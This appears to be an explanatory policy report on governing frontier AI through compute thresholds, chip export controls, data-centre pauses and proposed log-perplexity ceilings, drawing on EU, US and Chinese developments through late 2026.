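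According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), these duties require the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and misuse. Most large developers plan to meet them by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to comply. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that the code requires a developer to have its safety framework in place at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and to give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

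The framework resembles the companies' own frontier safety policies, and the developer again writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. If our model fails them, the developer has to add safeguards. After release, the developer would have two to 15 days under the code to make an initial report of a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, have models recalled from the market and impose fines. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. However, developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed other rules but kept the duties for general-purpose models, according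 to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

A recall could cost a company more than any fine if Europe is a large market for it, and the threat might make it delay a release or add safeguards it would otherwise skip. A recall would not stop the company from training a larger model. It is less clear how the Act treats models that a company uses only internally. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research concluding that the Act applies to AI systems deployed internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what developers must do when they run such systems.

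### Pressure to change the 10^25 figure

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art" (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can do this by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In September, Ansari still gave the threshold in force as 10^25.

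Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. To cover every model at least as capable as 10^25 FLOP allowed when the Act entered into force in August 2024, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would have had to drop to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by August 2026. A threshold meant to cover only models near the frontier has to rise with the largest training runs. If those grew fivefold each year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by the same date, more than 200 times the lower figure.

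The Act's definition favours the second aim because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model appears. So a developer and a biologist worried about pathogens could both call the present figure outdated, though the developer would want it raised and the biologist would want it lowered.

### How many models have crossed each line

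By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models, from twelve developers, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but could not rule them out. The 33 include models from companies that few people would consider frontier developers, such as the oil company Aramco. Only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, a speculative figure) had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The list predates Grok 4.

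These estimates are rough, and Epoch AI considers only nine of the 33 precise and ten speculative. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2 when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew. The count also includes only publicly known models.

The totals have probably grown considerably since. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator that could once have known every model above its threshold would then have to choose which ones to examine closely.

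A threshold that moved with the frontier would avoid most of this growth. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 exceed a tenth of the largest training run's compute. But a moving threshold would exempt older models that people were still using, unless the law kept them covered.

### What developers did in response

Developers' best-documented responses to these laws are written policies and commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI published separate safety frameworks for their legal duties, and most leading developers signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

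It is much harder to tell whether anyone trained a smaller model because of a threshold. If developers were avoiding the EU line, there should be many models just below it and few just above. Epoch AI's list places six models just above it, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But several of them came out before the Act was law, and outside estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a model at 9 × 10^24 from one at 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could have cut a training run by a fifth to stay below the line without anyone outside noticing.

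The leading developers clearly did not keep their models below either threshold. Grok-3 used about 46 times the EU threshold and more than four times the American one. A company that expects to earn billions from a model would lose more by making it smaller and weaker than it would save by avoiding the reporting requirements. A small company whose model would only just cross a threshold has a stronger incentive to stay below it, so any effect on model size is most likely to be found among such companies.

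The best-known delays of European AI releases are weak evidence about the effect of compute thresholds. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. It built the largest on a text model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25, and Meta objected mainly to privacy rules for training data. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU about eleven weeks later. Epoch AI suspects that Sora exceeded the threshold, but the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, and OpenAI also kept Sora out of Britain and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply.

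Such delays are at most evidence that European regulation in general affects release dates. Showing that a compute threshold changed a model would probably require a company's internal plans from before and after the law.

### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's training compute is a good indicator of what the model can do. This is true for models built by similar methods in the same year, but the assumption has become less reliable as developers have found ways to improve their models besides using more training compute.

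The most important is better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even the lowest of these matters for a fixed threshold. If a model takes 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency triples every year, an equally capable model will take

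10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

two years later, and will drop below the EU line about a month after that. At a sixtyfold gain it would get there in about seven months. The estimates vary so much partly because it is hard to separate better algorithms from better data and additional post-training.

DeepSeek-V3 is a real example. It has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only part of itself, about 37 billion parameters, for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

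6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 scores higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (133 versus 126). The law counts operations that the hardware actually performs, so it would be wrong to use all 671 billion parameters in the formula. Doing so would give about 6 × 10^25 and put V3 well above the threshold.

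DeepSeek made R1 from V3 with more post-training, and R1 scores 140. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU threshold therefore triggers a presumption of systemic risk for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for the higher-scoring R1. The Commission would have to designate R1 individually to apply the same rules to it.

The EU and California both count the compute used in post-training, so R1 does not reflect a gap in what they count. Post-training improved the model much more per operation than additional pretraining would have. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February, because it got better returns from post-training a smaller model. On that estimate, a regulator ranking the two by compute would have placed GPT-5, the more capable model, below GPT-4.5.

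Inference compute can also make up for a smaller training run. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem in 10 per cent of attempts, and a program can check whether an answer is right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The training compute is unchanged, but a user who can run 20 attempts has a far more useful tool. Reasoning models get part of this gain by working longer on one attempt. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with heavy inference. His figures are illustrative, not measured, and the gain will be smaller for tasks whose answers nobody can check quickly. He finds that neither the EU Act nor the former American order bases any duty on inference.

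Models can also learn from a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. A company might use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then 5 × 10^24 to train a small one on the large model's outputs, including the compute used to generate them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model counts as 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even though it may come close to the large one on many tasks. Adding the large model's compute to every small model's total would also be odd, since one large model can be used to train dozens of small ones of very different ability.

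Compute still matters at the frontier. Better algorithms help the companies with the most chips at least as much as anyone else, and those companies still build most of the strongest models. Compute therefore remains a fairly good way to find the companies most likely to build the next leading model, even though it has become a poor way to tell which of two models from different years is more dangerous.

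A somewhat inaccurate compute threshold is tolerable in a law that only triggers paperwork, but not in a cap meant to keep a dangerous model from existing. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a proposed treaty that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, and notes that the treaty would also have to restrict research into more efficient training. Otherwise governments would have to keep lowering the cap, until a dangerous model might need so few chips that nobody could find them.

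### The case for a cheap first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute as an initial filter. It is available before training, is easy to calculate, and correlates with capability well enough to exclude the vast majority of AI models, so regulators can look closely at the rest. Heim and Koessler do not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls for a ceiling on compute, also defends it as an objective measure that allows early intervention, but concedes that new training methods would soon make any fixed number obsolete.

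Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disagrees. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. A threshold also does not account for how people use a model after training. A moderately capable model that hospitals or power companies depend on could do more harm than a stronger one used by a few researchers.

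Bommasani and colleagues take a position between the two, though closer to Heim and Koessler's. They advise against using compute thresholds alone and think that such thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply first screen. They add that different kinds of model, such as text and video models, need very different amounts of compute for reasons unrelated to danger.

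Hooker is right that a compute threshold is a poor measure of risk, but it can still be a useful filter if it seldom misses a dangerous model, even if it often catches harmless ones. Compute thresholds now miss some dangerous models. This is the more serious error, because the developer of a harmless model that is wrongly included fills in forms and can ask the Commission to exempt it, while a dangerous model that is wrongly excluded might not be examined at all. A first filter should therefore be set low, but Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and checking each of them would now take a lot of work.

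Compute is also harder to verify than defenders of compute thresholds sometimes imply. Companies that run data centres could in principle confirm how much compute a customer used, but the largest developers increasingly run their own data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing law has an independent technical means of checking the compute a developer reports. Developers could also arrange their training to fall outside a threshold, so relying on one number is risky. Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier AI rules in New York under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered, and many reported nothing.

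### Revenue, capability tests and other triggers

Bommasani and colleagues compare the alternatives by when a developer first knows the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

| Trigger | When it is known | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through data-centre operators | Misses efficient models |
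| Revenue or staff | Every year | Usually, from company accounts | Misses small developers with strong models |
| Capability tests | After at least some training | Yes, with access to the model | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| Number of users | After release | Partly | Too late to affect training |

A revenue threshold exempts start-ups and covers companies that can afford to comply, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's AI is. DeepSeek was a small company when it released V3, and a retailer with billions in sales may only be experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise against using ordinary measures of company size as regulatory triggers.

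Capability tests most directly measure what lawmakers care about. If the aim is to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks, a law could apply to any model that finds software flaws above a certain rate. It would cover an efficient model like R1 and could exempt a large but harmless one. But it could not easily require anything before training, and it would put the same pressure on honest testing that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

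Which models a law covers depends partly on how it combines triggers. California requires both high compute and high revenue for its main duties, so those duties don't apply if either falls below its threshold. The EU accepts either high compute or a designation by the Commission, which can consider benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria don't cover. The EU's approach covers more of the efficient models, but only if officials notice them and act, and developers can't be sure in advance which rules will apply.

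Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI without a fixed number, as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition changes as the field advances and applies equally to efficient and expensive models. However, it requires an agreed measure of performance, and developers may not know whether they are covered until they see what their rivals have released. The ceilings proposed in November 2026 instead use log-perplexity, which developers can measure during training.

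One workable arrangement would use a compute threshold to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and use the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs. Developers would then know their first duties before training, and an efficient model below the threshold could still come under the rules through designation. The EU already has most of the legal provisions for this, but it still needs a reliable way to check compute figures and enough staff to find models below the threshold.

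## Limits on chips and data centres

Governments can restrict the supply of computing power by controlling who may buy AI chips or by refusing to approve data centres, whereas compute thresholds in law don't limit how many chips a developer can buy. They have mostly restricted supply because of rivalry with other countries or worries about electricity, and seldom for AI safety. These restrictions are still the best available evidence of what developers do when they can't get the compute they want.

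### How the American controls measure a chip

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it imposed the requirement because China was using advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. Officials would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", so exporters could expect a refusal.

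The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800

The rule multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers because a chip can do more operations a second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with the full processing speed of the originals but links of only 400 gigabytes a second. Slower links hinder training because thousands of chips have to exchange partial results constantly, but good engineers can work around much of the problem.

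A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) conceded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The revision dropped the link-speed condition and required a licence for any chip that scored 4,800 or more on the product of speed and bits, now called total processing performance. A data-centre chip that scored 1,600 or more also needed a licence if its performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same power from many small chips. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries because Chinese companies had been buying through foreign subsidiaries.

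For chips somewhat below these limits, exporters only had to notify the bureau in advance. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was exempt even from notification. Its total is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under one notification rule's minimum of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is under the other rule's minimum of 3.2. But the H20 is good at inference because its memory is faster than that of the much more powerful H100.

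| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025, allowed again from that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### The diffusion rule and the H20 and H200 decisions

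The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips, with terms that varied by country group, and introduced the first export controls on model weights (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, 2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Companies therefore never had to comply, although they may have changed their plans while they expected to.

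In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for the H20, and Nvidia said it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The administration reversed the policy that summer after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 8 December 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in exchange for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The formal rule followed in January 2026. According to JD Supra (2026), it covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, a limit that excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

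Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains that sales of each approved product to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and that a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped such sales would slow China's effort to develop its own chips without giving up the American lead.

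By 11 May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* said that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which was promoting Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200.

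Nvidia did later sell China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these products to China, without explaining why.

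If the Hong Kong figure is right, the 600,000 H200s would perform about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, almost four times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Nobody would use them all for one training run, but they would have greatly eased the shortage. For much of 2026, then, the Chinese government set the binding limit on the country's supply of H200s. It evidently thought that independence from American chips was worth some delay in AI.

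### Rented chips and the bills before Congress

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). American officials had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore calls the rule that closed this route a significant policy shift, and questions whether the bureau had the authority to make it.

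That rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s or H200s. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million units. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also adds licence requirements for chips sent to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

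The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is several times what Nvidia would earn in a year from licensed sales to China at the October quarter's rate. If the forecast is roughly right, foreign data centres had become a much larger source of American compute for Chinese companies than legal imports.

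Nvidia expected no loss of total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies likewise argued of earlier controls that any chips sold to China would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere, especially in the United States. Nvidia disputed this for the weaker H20. Where Allen is right, export controls move AI compute to American developers without reducing the world's total. Those developers can then train larger models sooner, so the controls may speed up frontier development instead of limiting it.

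Three bills would put more of this policy into law:

- The AI Overwatch Act would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to them.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories.
- The Match Act would press allies to stop selling China certain chipmaking equipment, and would have the administration impose controls abroad if negotiations failed.

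The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to put all three bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Lau and colleagues described the ban on chip sales in a November draft as permanent, whereas Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. Nvidia had persuaded Congress to remove from the previous year's defence bill a weaker measure that would have given American buyers priority.

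### What Chinese developers did with fewer chips

Chinese developers have said repeatedly that they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In November 2025 Tencent said it would invest less that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Two months later Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing power might be ten to a hundred times greater and that serving customers used up most of what his team had. These companies have a reason to emphasise the shortage, since it makes their results look more impressive, but Tencent was disclosing its own spending to investors.

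Hardware estimates support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's data from May 2025 put about 75 per cent of the computing power of known AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though the data covered only a minority of the world's clusters. Epoch AI also found that the training compute of leading Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold elsewhere. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of 4.6 in three years.

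DeepSeek's V3 shows how a developer can adapt to chip limits. The H800 had slow links between chips, so DeepSeek redesigned its training around them. It reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data and overlapped this communication with calculation. It also restricted each token to parts of the model on at most four servers, and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take less time to process and move.

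The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This widely quoted figure covers only one successful run. It excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, which are part of the cost of developing the ability to do such a run.

DeepSeek remained short of compute despite its efficiency. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed R2, the planned successor to R1, after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. American export controls and Chinese industrial policy therefore both contributed to the delay.

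Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close to the frontier. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. That comparison included American open models such as Llama, so it does not measure China's lag specifically. Both estimates use public benchmark scores, which exclude unreleased American models and probably overstate the capability of models whose developers train with the benchmarks in mind.

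### Causes other than the controls

Controls alone don't explain how much compute Chinese developers had or how well their models did.

Some Chinese developers had stockpiles of chips. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rule, and the H800s DeepSeek used to train V3 were legal to import for about a year. A control on new sales limits developers only as existing chips wear out or become too weak, so the models of 2023 and 2024 provide little evidence of its full effect. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

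China also makes its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number his department later approved for export. But many of Huawei's earlier chips used processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Allen has estimated that TSMC made more than two million of these processors for a customer that turned out to be acting for Huawei.

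Training a model on the outputs of American models, known as distillation, also saves compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its count. If the accusation is right, part of China's apparent efficiency depended on expensive training runs in the United States, and China's lag might widen if American companies withheld more of their models.

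V3 shows how hard these causes are to separate. It scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months earlier, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. At the rates cited earlier, a factor of 3 to 60 a year, ordinary algorithmic progress would account for a factor of 1.7 to 7.7 over six months. Skill, distillation or an error in the compute estimate for Claude could account for the rest.

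### A wider gap or better engineering

Supporters think the controls have kept Chinese developers from matching the scale of American training. The growth figures and the developers' complaints are consistent with this. However, the slower Chinese growth that Epoch AI measured began about a year before the controls, so something else, such as less investment, must explain part of it.

Critics think the controls mainly led Chinese companies to use chips efficiently and gave Huawei a protected market. DeepSeek's workarounds for slow links between chips are good evidence of the first effect, because they directly addressed the 2022 rule's limit. Its 8-bit arithmetic and mixture-of-experts design are weaker evidence, because they save money for any developer, and Google had trained very large mixture-of-experts models before the controls. China was already funding its own semiconductor industry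 long before 2022, and Huawei announced its first large AI training chip in 2018. The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips, but Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it would have promoted them anyway.

The two positions are compatible, because a company can become more efficient and still fall behind when better-supplied rivals can copy its published methods and apply them to more chips. The evidence for a wider gap in scale is currently stronger than the evidence for a lasting advantage in efficiency.

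Several kinds of evidence would help to settle how much the controls contributed:

- **Equal-compute comparisons.** If scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, their models should outperform American ones trained with the same compute in the same months, even without distillation. American companies would have to publish their compute figures for anyone to check.
- **What companies did with the H200s they got.** With 10,000 of them, running as in the earlier example, a company could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nine times V3's total. Larger models soon afterwards would suggest that chips had been the constraint.
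- **The lag after November 2026.** If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, once companies have lost rented capacity abroad, the earlier closeness probably owed a lot to that capacity. Nvidia's halt to shipments in the same month will make the causes difficult to separate.

### Pauses on data-centre approvals

A government can also restrict compute by refusing permission to build data centres or connect them to the electricity grid. It usually does this to protect the grid, water supplies or nearby residents, so the restriction applies to all computing, from video streaming to AI.

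Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 until January 2022 because of their demand for land and power. Developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead, and Malaysia later became one of the main places where Chinese companies rented American chips. The pause did far more to move computing than to reduce it. Malaysia is now becoming stricter too. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

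Texas, where OpenAI has its first large Stargate site, ordered a pause on data-centre approvals in August 2026. Whatever its exact terms, the pause could hardly have affected any model by the end of the year, because a large data centre usually takes at least a year to build after approval. A project stopped that August would have begun training models in late 2027 at the earliest. Developers could also look for sites in other states during the pause.

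The effect of an approval pause also depends on the size of the sites it covers. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 160,000 H200s at 40 per cent of peak speed. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 230 megawatts. A pause that exempted sites of that size, or projects already under way, would have almost no effect on the next generation of training runs. To detect an effect on AI, one would need to find a planned training cluster that lost its place in the queue, see whether its owner found power elsewhere, and compare the date training began with the original schedule. Construction records and satellite images can show the first two, but only the developer knows the training dates.

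## Proposed ceilings on capability and pace

A developer that can't get more chips can still build better models with the ones it has. In the second half of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Anthropic's chief executive and two independent researchers proposed limits on frontier models themselves or on the research that produces them. None of these proposals is binding yet.

OpenAI had already suggested such a limit in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after that year's pause letter. The company wrote that leading developers could agree to hold the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", but it did not name a rate or a unit for measuring one. It also wanted an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most powerful systems.

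### A limit on prediction error

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass these limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The measure uses only the probability p of the token that really came next, and averages over all N tokens:

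L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token)

Perplexity is the exponential of L. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to the three tokens in a text. With natural logarithms, L is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 ≈ 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have an L of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Converting OpenAI's figures depends on which logarithm it used, and it is much more likely to have used natural logarithms than base-2. Pachocki equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which standard machine-learning software calculates with natural logarithms. As a rough check, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plots the model's error on internal code in bits, which come from base-2 logarithms, and GPT-4 lies somewhat above 1. Pachocki's value for GPT-4 is 0.91, which equals 1.31 bits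 if his logarithms are natural. The two tests may have used different code, so this comparison is only supporting evidence.

| Model or level | L | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

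The "typical probability" is a geometric mean, the exponential of −L. It rose by only ten percentage points between the model behind the original ChatGPT and one that produces new mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, Pachocki does not know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he said OpenAI might not be testing for them.

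A ceiling on L would close one gap in compute thresholds. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, but they don't change the L at which that ability is reached. Developers already track L during pretraining, and they could often tell before a run starts whether it would pass the limit, because they can forecast the final L from much smaller runs. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

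Pachocki wants an agreement soon because he thinks AI-driven research could lead to a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". OpenAI's L fell much faster in 2026 than before, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation. Pachocki expects AI to speed up work on monitoring as well, but probably not enough to keep up.

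He gave one example of what developers might have to achieve before passing the first limit: a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

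### What log-perplexity misses

The biggest weakness of a ceiling on L is that capability can rise while L barely changes. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* finds little difference on OpenAI's own graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. Most of that gain came from post-training and reasoning, which don't lower the pretrained model's L. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a ceiling just below GPT-4's value, they might have ruled out GPT-4.5, a larger model, while allowing the more capable GPT-5.2.

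In Zvi's view, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so L may now track capability better than it did between 2023 and 2025. But a ceiling would weaken that link, because developers who couldn't lower L further would put their effort back into post-training and inference. Pachocki admits that L misses such gains and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. Those evaluations would need their own limits to restrict the gains that L misses.

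It is also unclear which capabilities a given limit on L would prevent. The mathematical results followed an upgrade to a model with an L of about 0.76, but Zvi asks how much of the jump came from better prediction, since everything else was improving too. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. Developers negotiating over 0.75 or 0.70 would therefore not know what either limit would prevent.

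L is also hard to compare across developers, because it is an average per token and they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total −log p of 900. One model's tokeniser, the program that divides the text, produces 1,000 tokens, so L is 0.90. The other produces 900 longer tokens, so L is 1.00. A developer close to a ceiling could therefore appear to move away from it by switching to longer tokens. Measuring bits per byte avoids this, since both models then score 900 / (4,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.32. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that unit for comparisons across laboratories.

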